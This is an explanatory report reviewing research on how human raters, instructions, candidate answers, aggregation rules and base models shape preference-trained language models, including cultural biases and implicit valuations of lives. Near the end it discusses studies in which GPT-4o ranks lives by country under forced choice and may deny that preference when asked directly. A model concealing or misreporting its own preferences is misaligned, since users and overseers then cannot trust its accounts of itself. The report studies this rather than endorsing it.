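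Anthropic didn't filter its raters by agreement. Bai and colleagues let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Coyne takes this as a sign that Anthropic was using raters as evidence, not as an extension of its own judgment. This approach allows the data to include judgments from raters who notice something the researchers missed. But Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest level of preference, which excluded the judgments of any rater who was only slightly moved by the birds' welfare.

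Filtering out raters can change the average rating even when the filter ignores their opinions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, removing them should have moved the average much less.

### Choosing the requests and the instructions

About 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and raters wrote the rest. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Raters marked only 1.1% of the training prompts as requests for a moral judgment. That wouldn't have included a request for a wedding menu, although the answer affects animals.

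Anthropic's raters wrote their own requests, so the company had less control over the topics. This doesn't remove a blind spot, because raters who never think about farmed animals are unlikely to ask about them.

Community Alignment combined the two methods. Zhang and colleagues invited raters to write some of the prompts about something that mattered to them, such as work, religion or politics. They had a language model generate the rest and told it to avoid a list of subjects that included politics, physical health and human rights. They may have had good reasons to avoid sensitive material. But many people answered the same generated prompts, so those are the prompts in the dataset that best show how people disagree, and they leave out some of the subjects on which people disagree most.

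Instructions also affect what raters notice. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the text contained violence, insulted a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, though raters could still flag harmful advice. The new questions were easier to answer from the text alone, but harm to people outside the conversation usually isn't visible there, and working it out takes the kind of speculation OpenAI wanted to avoid.

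The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations defined harm more fully, as physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment, or institutions or resources that human wellbeing depends on. The mention of the environment might benefit future people. The definition doesn't mention animals, so a rater following it closely would count a farmed chicken only as someone's property. When two answers were harmful in different ways, raters had to mark down the one more likely to harm an "end user", meaning the people the task would affect most. During training, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a rater who chose the cheap wedding menu would have been following the instructions even if they had thought about the birds.

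More specific rules can help raters with the harms those rules cover. Coyne describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters in 2022 whether answers broke particular rules, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice. Raters no longer had to think of those problems on their own, but the rules didn't help them with problems DeepMind hadn't listed.

Each item on the *PrivacyAlign* rating form identifies an absent party, the person whose information is at stake, and raters mark whether each answer leaks any of that information. After raters submit a judgment and an explanation, the form shows them an AI-written comparison of the two answers and lets them make changes. Raters can therefore correct an oversight without the AI shaping their initial view. A form for judging menus could name the workers and animals in the same way.

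### Answers that nobody offers

Even an attentive rater with good instructions can choose only from the answers on the screen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, raters can't show a preference for a religious one by choosing among them. Similarly, if all the wedding menus a model suggests use the cheapest chicken, raters can't show a preference for anything else.

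To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared the values people prefer in a chatbot's answers with the values models express. They concentrated on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice, and are more accepting of social change.
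- **Survival versus self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, tolerance, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and each person judged 20 of them. Every prompt came with a set of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. The value dimension was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions in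 70% of the sets, and gender roles or individualism in the rest.

Each person's score on the first dimension was the average of their choices, with a secular-rational answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The second dimension was scored the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. Scores varied widely within each of the five countries but were similar across them, so most of the disagreement on these everyday prompts was between people in the same country.

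The models varied far less. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which values the answers expressed. GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time on the hand-picked answers whose values the researchers already knew. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

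Only 41% of people had overall preferences within the range of the models' English answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It doesn't measure the share of answers that people liked.

The 41% also leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two answers out of four. This is reasonable for measuring values, but it discards most of the American choices, and people may have picked the default because they liked it. The other 59% therefore don't necessarily dislike what models write. When the researchers put those choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression,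 though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

The results for candidate answers are more relevant to training. Developers usually generate candidates by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of the sets of four answers produced this way included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Making the word choice more random didn't reliably add variety in values.

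The researchers got much better results by asking a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" all at once. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the request named neither. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

Generating more answers in the usual way would be a poor substitute. If each answer independently has the same chance p of expressing traditional values, 15% coverage from four answers means 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, so p is about 4%. A rater would then have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

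### Training on answers that barely differ

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the choice of candidates matters for training. They took prompts from PRISM, whose raters came from many countries, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. The first came from running a single Llama model repeatedly, the second from the 21 models PRISM originally used, and the third from asking a single Llama model for diverse values. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value.

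The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models by four methods. The simplest put ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods further trained the fine-tuned model with either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. The table gives the results for the larger model when the target was traditional values. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found the steered model's answer more traditional than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

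| Method | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

No human raters took part in this experiment. The judge looked for traditional values in every set, so inattention can't explain why training achieved so little with the ordinary candidates. Even human raters without a blind spot could have taught the model little, because the answers hardly differed in how far they expressed those values. Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, since they mostly leaned the same way.

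The judge agreed with hand labels on only about 86% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. It also graded the trained models, so the results show how well the models learned its preferences, not whether people would like their answers. Asking for diverse values didn't help in every case. When the researchers steered the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt, it scored 43% with the diverse candidates and 49% with PRISM's original ones.

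Zhang and colleagues are more confident that the usual method fails than that theirs works generally. They chose two value dimensions in advance and tested their method only on those. Both describe differences between people's values, and neither measures concern for animals. A model asked for four wedding menus with diverse values might offer a frugal one, a lavish one, a religious one and a health-conscious one, and use the cheapest chicken in all four. Raters are guaranteed the option of a menu that is better for the birds only if the developer thinks to ask for one.

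## Does the choice of raters change the trained model?

The choice of raters does change the trained model, but in the most direct experiment so far the change was small. To show that raters cause a behaviour, a researcher would change only the raters and keep the prompts, the candidate answers, the base model (the model before preference training) and the training method the same. Otherwise, if a model ignores chickens, the habit may have come from pre-training text or from the developer's instructions and example answers, rather than from the raters.

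The researcher would also need to know how much two models differ by chance. Even two rater pools drawn from the same population will give different ratings, which will produce slightly different models.

### An experiment that changed the raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this design. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each judged five answers to prompts about gender. A model without safety filters wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs.

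Some groups rated answers differently. According to the paper's regression tables, men's odds of agreeing that an answer was toxic were 18% lower than women's, which the paper describes as rating answers "18% less toxic". If half of women agreed, about 45% of men would. The last column of the table converts the other differences in the same way.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds | Share agreeing, if half of the comparison group agrees |
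|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

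Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven small open models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between White and Black raters' models was 4.7 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

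Oddly, the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, even though these participants gave the answers higher marks for it. More generous ratings alone shouldn't cause this, because DPO learns from which answer got the higher rating, and adding a point to every rating leaves the order unchanged. The groups probably also differed in which answers they rated higher. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, judges empathy more as White liberals do, in which case models trained on White liberals' ratings would score higher without being better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 test answers, which is reassuring about its general competence but doesn't show whose idea of empathy its scores reflect.

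A more serious problem is that the groups rated different selections from the same pool of answers. The study's 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of each quality, so they covered at most 690 of the 1,761 pairs. An equal number of ratings from White participants would have covered a different selection. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore come from which answers each group rated. Repeating the training on seven base models doesn't rule this out, because all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings. Splitting the women at random into two halves and training a model on each would have shown how large a gap can arise by chance, but none of the paper's four experiments did this. The reported p-values, between 0.001 and 0.01, are therefore probably too low.

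Raters within the same group also often disagreed, so a model trained on "women's ratings" learns from ratings that often conflict. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

The experiment is still good evidence that raters' judgments carry over into a model. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, because all the raters were given a definition of toxicity and asked to rate it, so they had to think about it. All the prompts concerned gender, so the results may not extend to other subjects, and they don't automatically extend to interests that no one asked the raters about.

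### Combining and discarding ratings

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they kept the same raters but changed how they combined the ratings. They combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on the results, and measured how much each model's toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the ratings were combined | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
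| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The absolute difference was 0.084, more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

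The differences in the table could also come from how much rating data each method discarded, rather than whose ratings they were. Averaging, like majority voting, reduces several ratings to one number, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all. Each answer had only about three raters, who chose among five options, so there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting must have worked much like picking one rater at random, and the two methods had similar results. Requiring unanimity discarded most of the data because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The experiment gives developers a good reason not to discard ratings, but it doesn't show that the discarded ratings came from people who had noticed something the others missed.

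Other technical choices mattered too. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, and training on yes-or-no ratings cut it by 0.198. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. A developer could recruit a very different pool of raters and then lose its effect on the model through an unrelated engineering decision.

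Training on emotional awareness ratings alone also cut toxicity by about 0.146, roughly 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity ratings. The covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts this kind of spillover.

Removing some raters also changes the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts and shifted ratings by 13 points, but these effects look smaller in the details of the study. They split about 100 raters at the median inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five raters, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

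The appendix gives these counts but not the total number of prompts. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or 28 (17 plus 11) of about 150. If the total was 150, the 18.6% combines both comparisons, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of verdicts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

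The inconsistency score measures how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of prompts scored by the same person. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who gives 20 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 90 to a graphic one looks less consistent than a rater who gives both 90. Consistent raters were also much stricter on average (the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65), so the filter may partly select people who call everything on a theme harmful.

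Developers couldn't easily predict which raters the filter would remove, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in how consistent raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no models on the filtered data, so their result applies only to the labels. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### What the base model brings with it

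In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) kept the preference data the same and changed the base model instead. A reward model is usually an adapted language model, so it starts with whatever that model learned in pre-training.

The researchers examined ten public reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every entry in its vocabulary. Christian had earlier used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

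The larger comparison used 54 variations of the question and lists of words that psychologists had classified. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart).

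Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the pre-trained Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on top of both models with identical data and settings, using varying amounts of data from two preference datasets. The difference was repeatable and, in their words, "surprisingly durable".

Planning a wedding menu is a very different task from giving a one-word answer, and neither "love" nor "freedom" concerns chickens. But the result suggests that if a preference dataset contains no information about chickens, the reward model probably keeps much of what its base model absorbed about them, rather than being neutral. Pre-training can then influence the final model both through the language model's starting habits, which the drift penalty helps preserve, and through habits the reward model keeps from its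 own base model.

### Audits of finished reward models

Testing existing reward models is much easier than training new ones. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven existing models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. For each question, Elle had each model score every answer, converted the scores into percentages that added up to 100, and measured how far these were from the percentages of each group that chose each answer.

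The seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising because most raters in the documented pools had degrees. Those raters didn't train these models, but it's hard to see why the raters who did would mostly lack degrees. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closeness of the match varied more between models than between groups.

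The method itself may explain some of this. Suppose a reward model gives 25% to each of four ordered answers to a question. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, it scores 0.93 with a group that splits 30–30–20–20 and 0.65 with a group that splits 70–20–5–5. A reward model that favors no answer therefore seems to represent divided groups well and united groups badly. Elle found that groups with more extreme political ideologies and some religious groups were among the worst matched, as they would be if the reward model favored no answer. Comparing each group with an even split would show how much of the ranking this effect accounts for.

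Even if the ranking is real, the audit can't show that raters caused it. The seven reward models differ in base model, preference data and training method, and three come from the same project, OpenAssistant. Similar raters could have produced the shared ranking, but so could similar pre-training text. The models also date from 2023, and Elle tested them in 2024.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the answer a person in PRISM preferred, then compared the results across groups. The clearest gaps were by religion, ethnicity and location. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched religious groups ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points across the models. Some of these gaps may be partly noise, since one model's 10-point gap by religion was not statistically significant.

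Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because data-labelling work is concentrated in a few regions with good English and low wages. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no records of who the raters were. Their most useful comparison is between two reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, which by their account share a base model but learned from different preference data. The gap by religion was 14.9 points for one and 9.9 for the other, and the gap by location was 8.1 and 5.1. Pre-training can't easily explain those differences. Different raters might, but preference datasets usually also differ in their prompts and candidate answers.

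### Tracing a shared taste into a model

Another approach is to look for the source of a habit that many models share. Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an early attempt to explain this, asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without such words, to see whether raters might have taught models to use them.

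Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had also gone through Meta's later training, which included DPO. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

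To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward generated many versions of the same abstracts. They chose 30 pairs that matched in content and length but differed in how many overused words they contained. Because readers had grown suspicious of "delve", they excluded versions containing the 21 most notorious words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since technology companies often hire raters there. About nine in ten were from Africa.

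Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference was statistically significant but so small that a rater would hardly notice it. The analysis excluded almost half of the ratings, mostly because 158 participants failed a check that they were reading the text. A commercial dataset with looser checks would include many such people, who could weaken or strengthen the preference.

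A crude calculation suggests that this weak preference can account for a noticeable increase in a word's use, but perhaps not for the most extreme increases. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate implies a reward difference of about 0.1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. Llama's use of "nuanced" rose roughly 84-fold, which would require a β of about 0.02. The calculation is crude because the versions differed in many words at once, and raters may like some of those words much more than others.

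Juzek and Ward showed that some people prefer the words and that a model uses them more after training, but these people didn't train that model and nobody trained a new one on their choices, so the evidence doesn't directly connect the two findings. Meta's later training also included instruction tuning and safety work, though Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that either causes word overuse. They also point out that raters and users may simply expect different things from scientific English, so it is debatable whether the preference is an error.

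*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives evidence about how raters score factual errors, while Shapira and colleagues' evidence on flattery concerns reward models and the answers they score highly. Neither study traces a single error from a known group of raters, through a reward model, to a model trained on those raters' judgments.

### Separating raters from pre-training and developers

Whether a study can blame the raters depends on what it changed and what it kept the same.

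| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | What the comparison can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, rater groups | The raters | Pool of answers, base models, training method | Effect of raters, mixed with chance differences in the answers they saw |
| Ali and colleagues, combining ratings | The aggregation rule | Raters, answers, base models | Effect of a developer's choice |
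| Christian and colleagues | The base model | Preference data, training settings | Effect of the base model |
| Li and colleagues, two Mistral models | The preference data | Base model | Joint effect of prompts, answers and raters |
| Juzek and Ward, two Llama versions | All training after pre-training | Pre-training | Joint effect of raters and Meta's other choices |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Which raters counted | Prompts | Effect on labels, not on a model |
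| Elle | Base model, data and method together | Survey questions | No single cause |

Comparing a model before and after preference training holds pre-training constant, but it doesn't separate the raters' influence from the developer's. During preference training, the developer also chooses the prompts, writes the instructions and often supplies example answers. If a model stops mentioning animal welfare after this training, the cause could be raters who never thought of it or a developer that told raters to reward brevity.

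To measure the contributions of both raters and pre-training, a researcher needs to test every combination of at least two rater pools and two base models. Suppose that with raters from pool P, 8% of the menus from the first base model include a dish that is better for chickens, compared with 20% of the menus from the second. With pool Q, the figures are 14% and 26%. Changing the raters then adds 6 percentage points on either base model, and changing the base model adds 12 with either pool. If the second base model's figure with pool Q were 40% instead, changing the raters would add 6 points on one base model and 20 on the other, so no single number could describe the raters' contribution. The group experiment by Ali and colleagues already has this structure, with pairs of rater groups and seven base models, but they designed it to measure the raters' effect, not to compare it with the effect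 of pre-training.

Comparing demographic groups is an awkward way to study an oversight, because the groups differ in many respects at once. If models trained on men's and women's ratings differ, one group may have noticed more, known more or cared more. It would be better to assign raters at random, extending the test suggested earlier, in which only some raters are reminded to consider the animals. Researchers could train a model on each group's ratings, starting from the same base model. Leaving two groups without the reminder would show how much the models differ by chance. If the reminded group's model suggested better treatment for chickens than the other two, by clearly more than those two differed, the raters' inattention would explain the gap.

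## How do models treat people in other countries and cultures?

If most raters come from a few countries, people elsewhere could lose out, both those who use the model and those affected by its answers to others. A couple in Lagos who ask a chatbot for a wedding menu may get worse help because few raters speak or live as they do. When a couple in Chicago ask where to buy cheap bridesmaids' dresses, the answer affects garment workers in Dhaka who will never see it. Unlike the couple in Lagos, these workers can't complain or switch to another chatbot.

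### What training does for users abroad

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models at several stages of training, from the base model to the finished chatbot. It tested nine small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which are now long out of date.

A test of dialects used transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word. Base models got about 5–8% right, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between dialects. Training raised accuracy for every dialect but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

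Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training changed it much less. The most likely cause is therefore the developer's choice of examples, though pre-training may have contributed more than the figures suggest. A model that fails over 90% of the time can't show much of a gap, even if it has learned American English better. Fine-tuning may have taught the model the task and so revealed a difference that was already there.

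Another reason human raters are unlikely to be the cause is that three of the four finished chatbots learned from comparisons made by an AI grader, GPT-4. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, used human feedback, but Meta had not released the version from before preference training, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of its training stages.

The results for other languages were better. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers were aiming for an English chatbot. About 13% of the examples used to fine-tune one model, Tülu, were not in English, apparently by accident. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse in six of the nine languages at finding answers in a passage. All four chatbots got worse at that task in Bengali. Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples included 71 in Bengali, and Zephyr's included none.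 The developers' choice of data explains this well, and changing the raters would probably have had little effect.

The models' opinions also shifted. On 245 survey questions, the base version of Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while Llama 2 Chat agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in agreement favoring Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the gap favoring them over Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Agreement with Germans and Australians didn't change significantly relative to Americans. Every model, including those trained on GPT-4's comparisons, went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans. American raters therefore can't be the direct cause in every case, although GPT-4 learned from human raters and may have passed on their preferences.

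These shifts are small, and the method used to measure them is unreliable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five newer models questions from the same survey collection. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Still, noise would be unlikely to push all of Ryan's models in the same direction.

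### A biased reward model that changed little

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of the countries closely matched American public opinion, with a rank correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.85 with one from 2023. The reward model gave low scores to countries in central Africa and the Middle East.

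The chatbot trained with this reward model didn't end up with the same ranking of countries. Its ranking, measured by the probability it gave each answer, stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues infer that if such questions don't come up in preference training, the reward model can't change the answers, and the attitudes from pre-training remain.

This limits how far a blind spot can spread. A reward model's bias affects the chatbot mainly on the kinds of prompts that training covers, so an audit of reward models like Elle's may find biases that users never encounter. But this evidence comes from one reward model, and the researchers compared probabilities, not the chatbot's written advice.

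### Recent models and their users

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries. On average, their advice was more individualist than the answers people in those countries had given to the World Values Survey. The difference was largest in Nigeria. In Japan, the models' advice was instead more traditional and group-minded than the survey answers supported.

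The Japanese result is hard to explain by raters rewarding their own individualism. A stereotype of Japan from pre-training text is a more plausible cause, but the audit covered only finished models, so it can't settle the question. Also, someone who gives a pollster a traditional answer may want less traditional advice about their own marriage.

Comparing models from different countries is a rough way to check how raters affect them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with people from both countries on a questionnaire about moral values. It found no evidence that Chinese models answered more like Chinese people, or American models more like Americans. The comparison doesn't establish whether Chinese developers mostly hire Chinese raters, but if they do, those raters had no detectable effect on the answers. Overlapping pre-training text or training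 on the output of American models would explain the similarity between the Chinese and American models.

A user's country can also affect how much money a model advises them to accept for their time. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied the user's country and the offer, from $1 to $25, then estimated the amount at which each model switched from no to yes. The last column of the table shows how often that amount was higher than a country's GDP per person would predict. A rough benchmark for even treatment is 50%.

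| Continent | Average payment accepted | Countries above the amount predicted from GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | $7.50 | 53% |
| Asia | $8.80 | 28% |
| Europe | $12.20 | 52% |
| North America | $9.30 | 41% |
| Oceania | $9.20 | 65% |
| South America | $8.70 | 24% |

The models accepted the smallest amounts on behalf of Africans, but those amounts exceeded what GDP predicted about as often as the amounts for Europeans did. By that standard, Asians and South Americans did worst. For two of the models, average income explained over 80% of the variation between countries. Economists often value time by what a person could have earned, so this pattern may reflect a fact the models learned from pre-training text rather than contempt for anyone. Still, an assistant acting for a user in Malawi has no obvious reason to accept less than it would for a user in Norway. He et al. take no position on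 which approach is fair. The amounts also depend on the wording of the prompt. With one version, Mistral's model held out for $25 in all 193 countries.

### Harms that only local raters would recognise

Raters are a more plausible cause when spotting a harm takes local knowledge. Suppose 3% of a pool know that a certain nickname is an ethnic slur in Kenya, and three raters judge each answer. The chance that none of the three recognises the slur is 0.97³, or about 91%. A majority vote flags the answer only if at least two recognise it, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. The base model may have learned from Kenyan writing that the word is offensive, but these ratings would do almost nothing to train it to avoid the word.

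This kind of omission comes from ignorance. Researchers could measure it by explaining the word to raters outside Kenya and counting the answers they flag only after the explanation.

German and American raters gave similar ratings in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, which suggests that people of different nationalities don't necessarily judge responses differently. However, the prompts about gender required little local knowledge.

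### How many American lives for one Japanese life?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o implicitly valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It treated roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. A simple bias towards the raters' own countries, passed on through training, should instead have led the model to value American lives highly.

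To get these figures, the researchers described two outcomes, each a number of lives saved in some country, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. It had to reply A or B. They asked each question in both orders, to cancel any habit of picking the first option, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

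P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which does much the same job as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. For each country, they then fitted a curve relating the utility to the number of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have slope a, the ratio is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so the same preference between countries produces a larger exchange rate when the model responds less to the number of people saved. For example, if saving one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American life, one Japanese life is worth ten American lives when a = 0.5 and about three when a = 1. The order of the countries is therefore better evidence than the ratio of ten to one.

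The question is also ambiguous because it asks which state of the world is preferable without making clear that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model might treat a rescue in Pakistan as better news because good medical care is scarcer there, without valuing the person's life more.

Khan and colleagues objected to the forced choice. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference", and it chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, the hierarchy reappeared.

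This shows that GPT-4o doesn't rank lives unless forced to choose, but it doesn't explain where the ranking comes from. If a model had no preference, its forced choices should favour each country about equally often once the order of the options is balanced. OpenAI may have trained the model to affirm that all lives are equal, which would produce the neutral answers without removing the underlying preference. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Which result matters more depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks for its opinion would probably be told that lives are equal, but a system that must allocate a fixed supply of medicine can't choose a neutral midpoint.

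In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the experiment on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 50 outcomes, 14 of which involved averting a death or adding a year of life in each of seven regions. The models reasoned briefly before choosing, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair among all 50 outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. A change of that size would turn a ratio of ten to one into about four to one.

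Some models ranked the human-life outcomes more consistently across settings than others did. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.98 for Claude and 0.80 for the smallest Llama model. But a model that always ranks averting a death above adding a year of life would average about 0.75 even if it ordered the regions at random. On that assumption, the Llama model's order of regions hardly carried over from one setting to another (a correlation of about 0.2), while Claude's mostly did (about 0.9). The preference between regions may therefore be a fairly stable feature of Claude but not of the Llama model.

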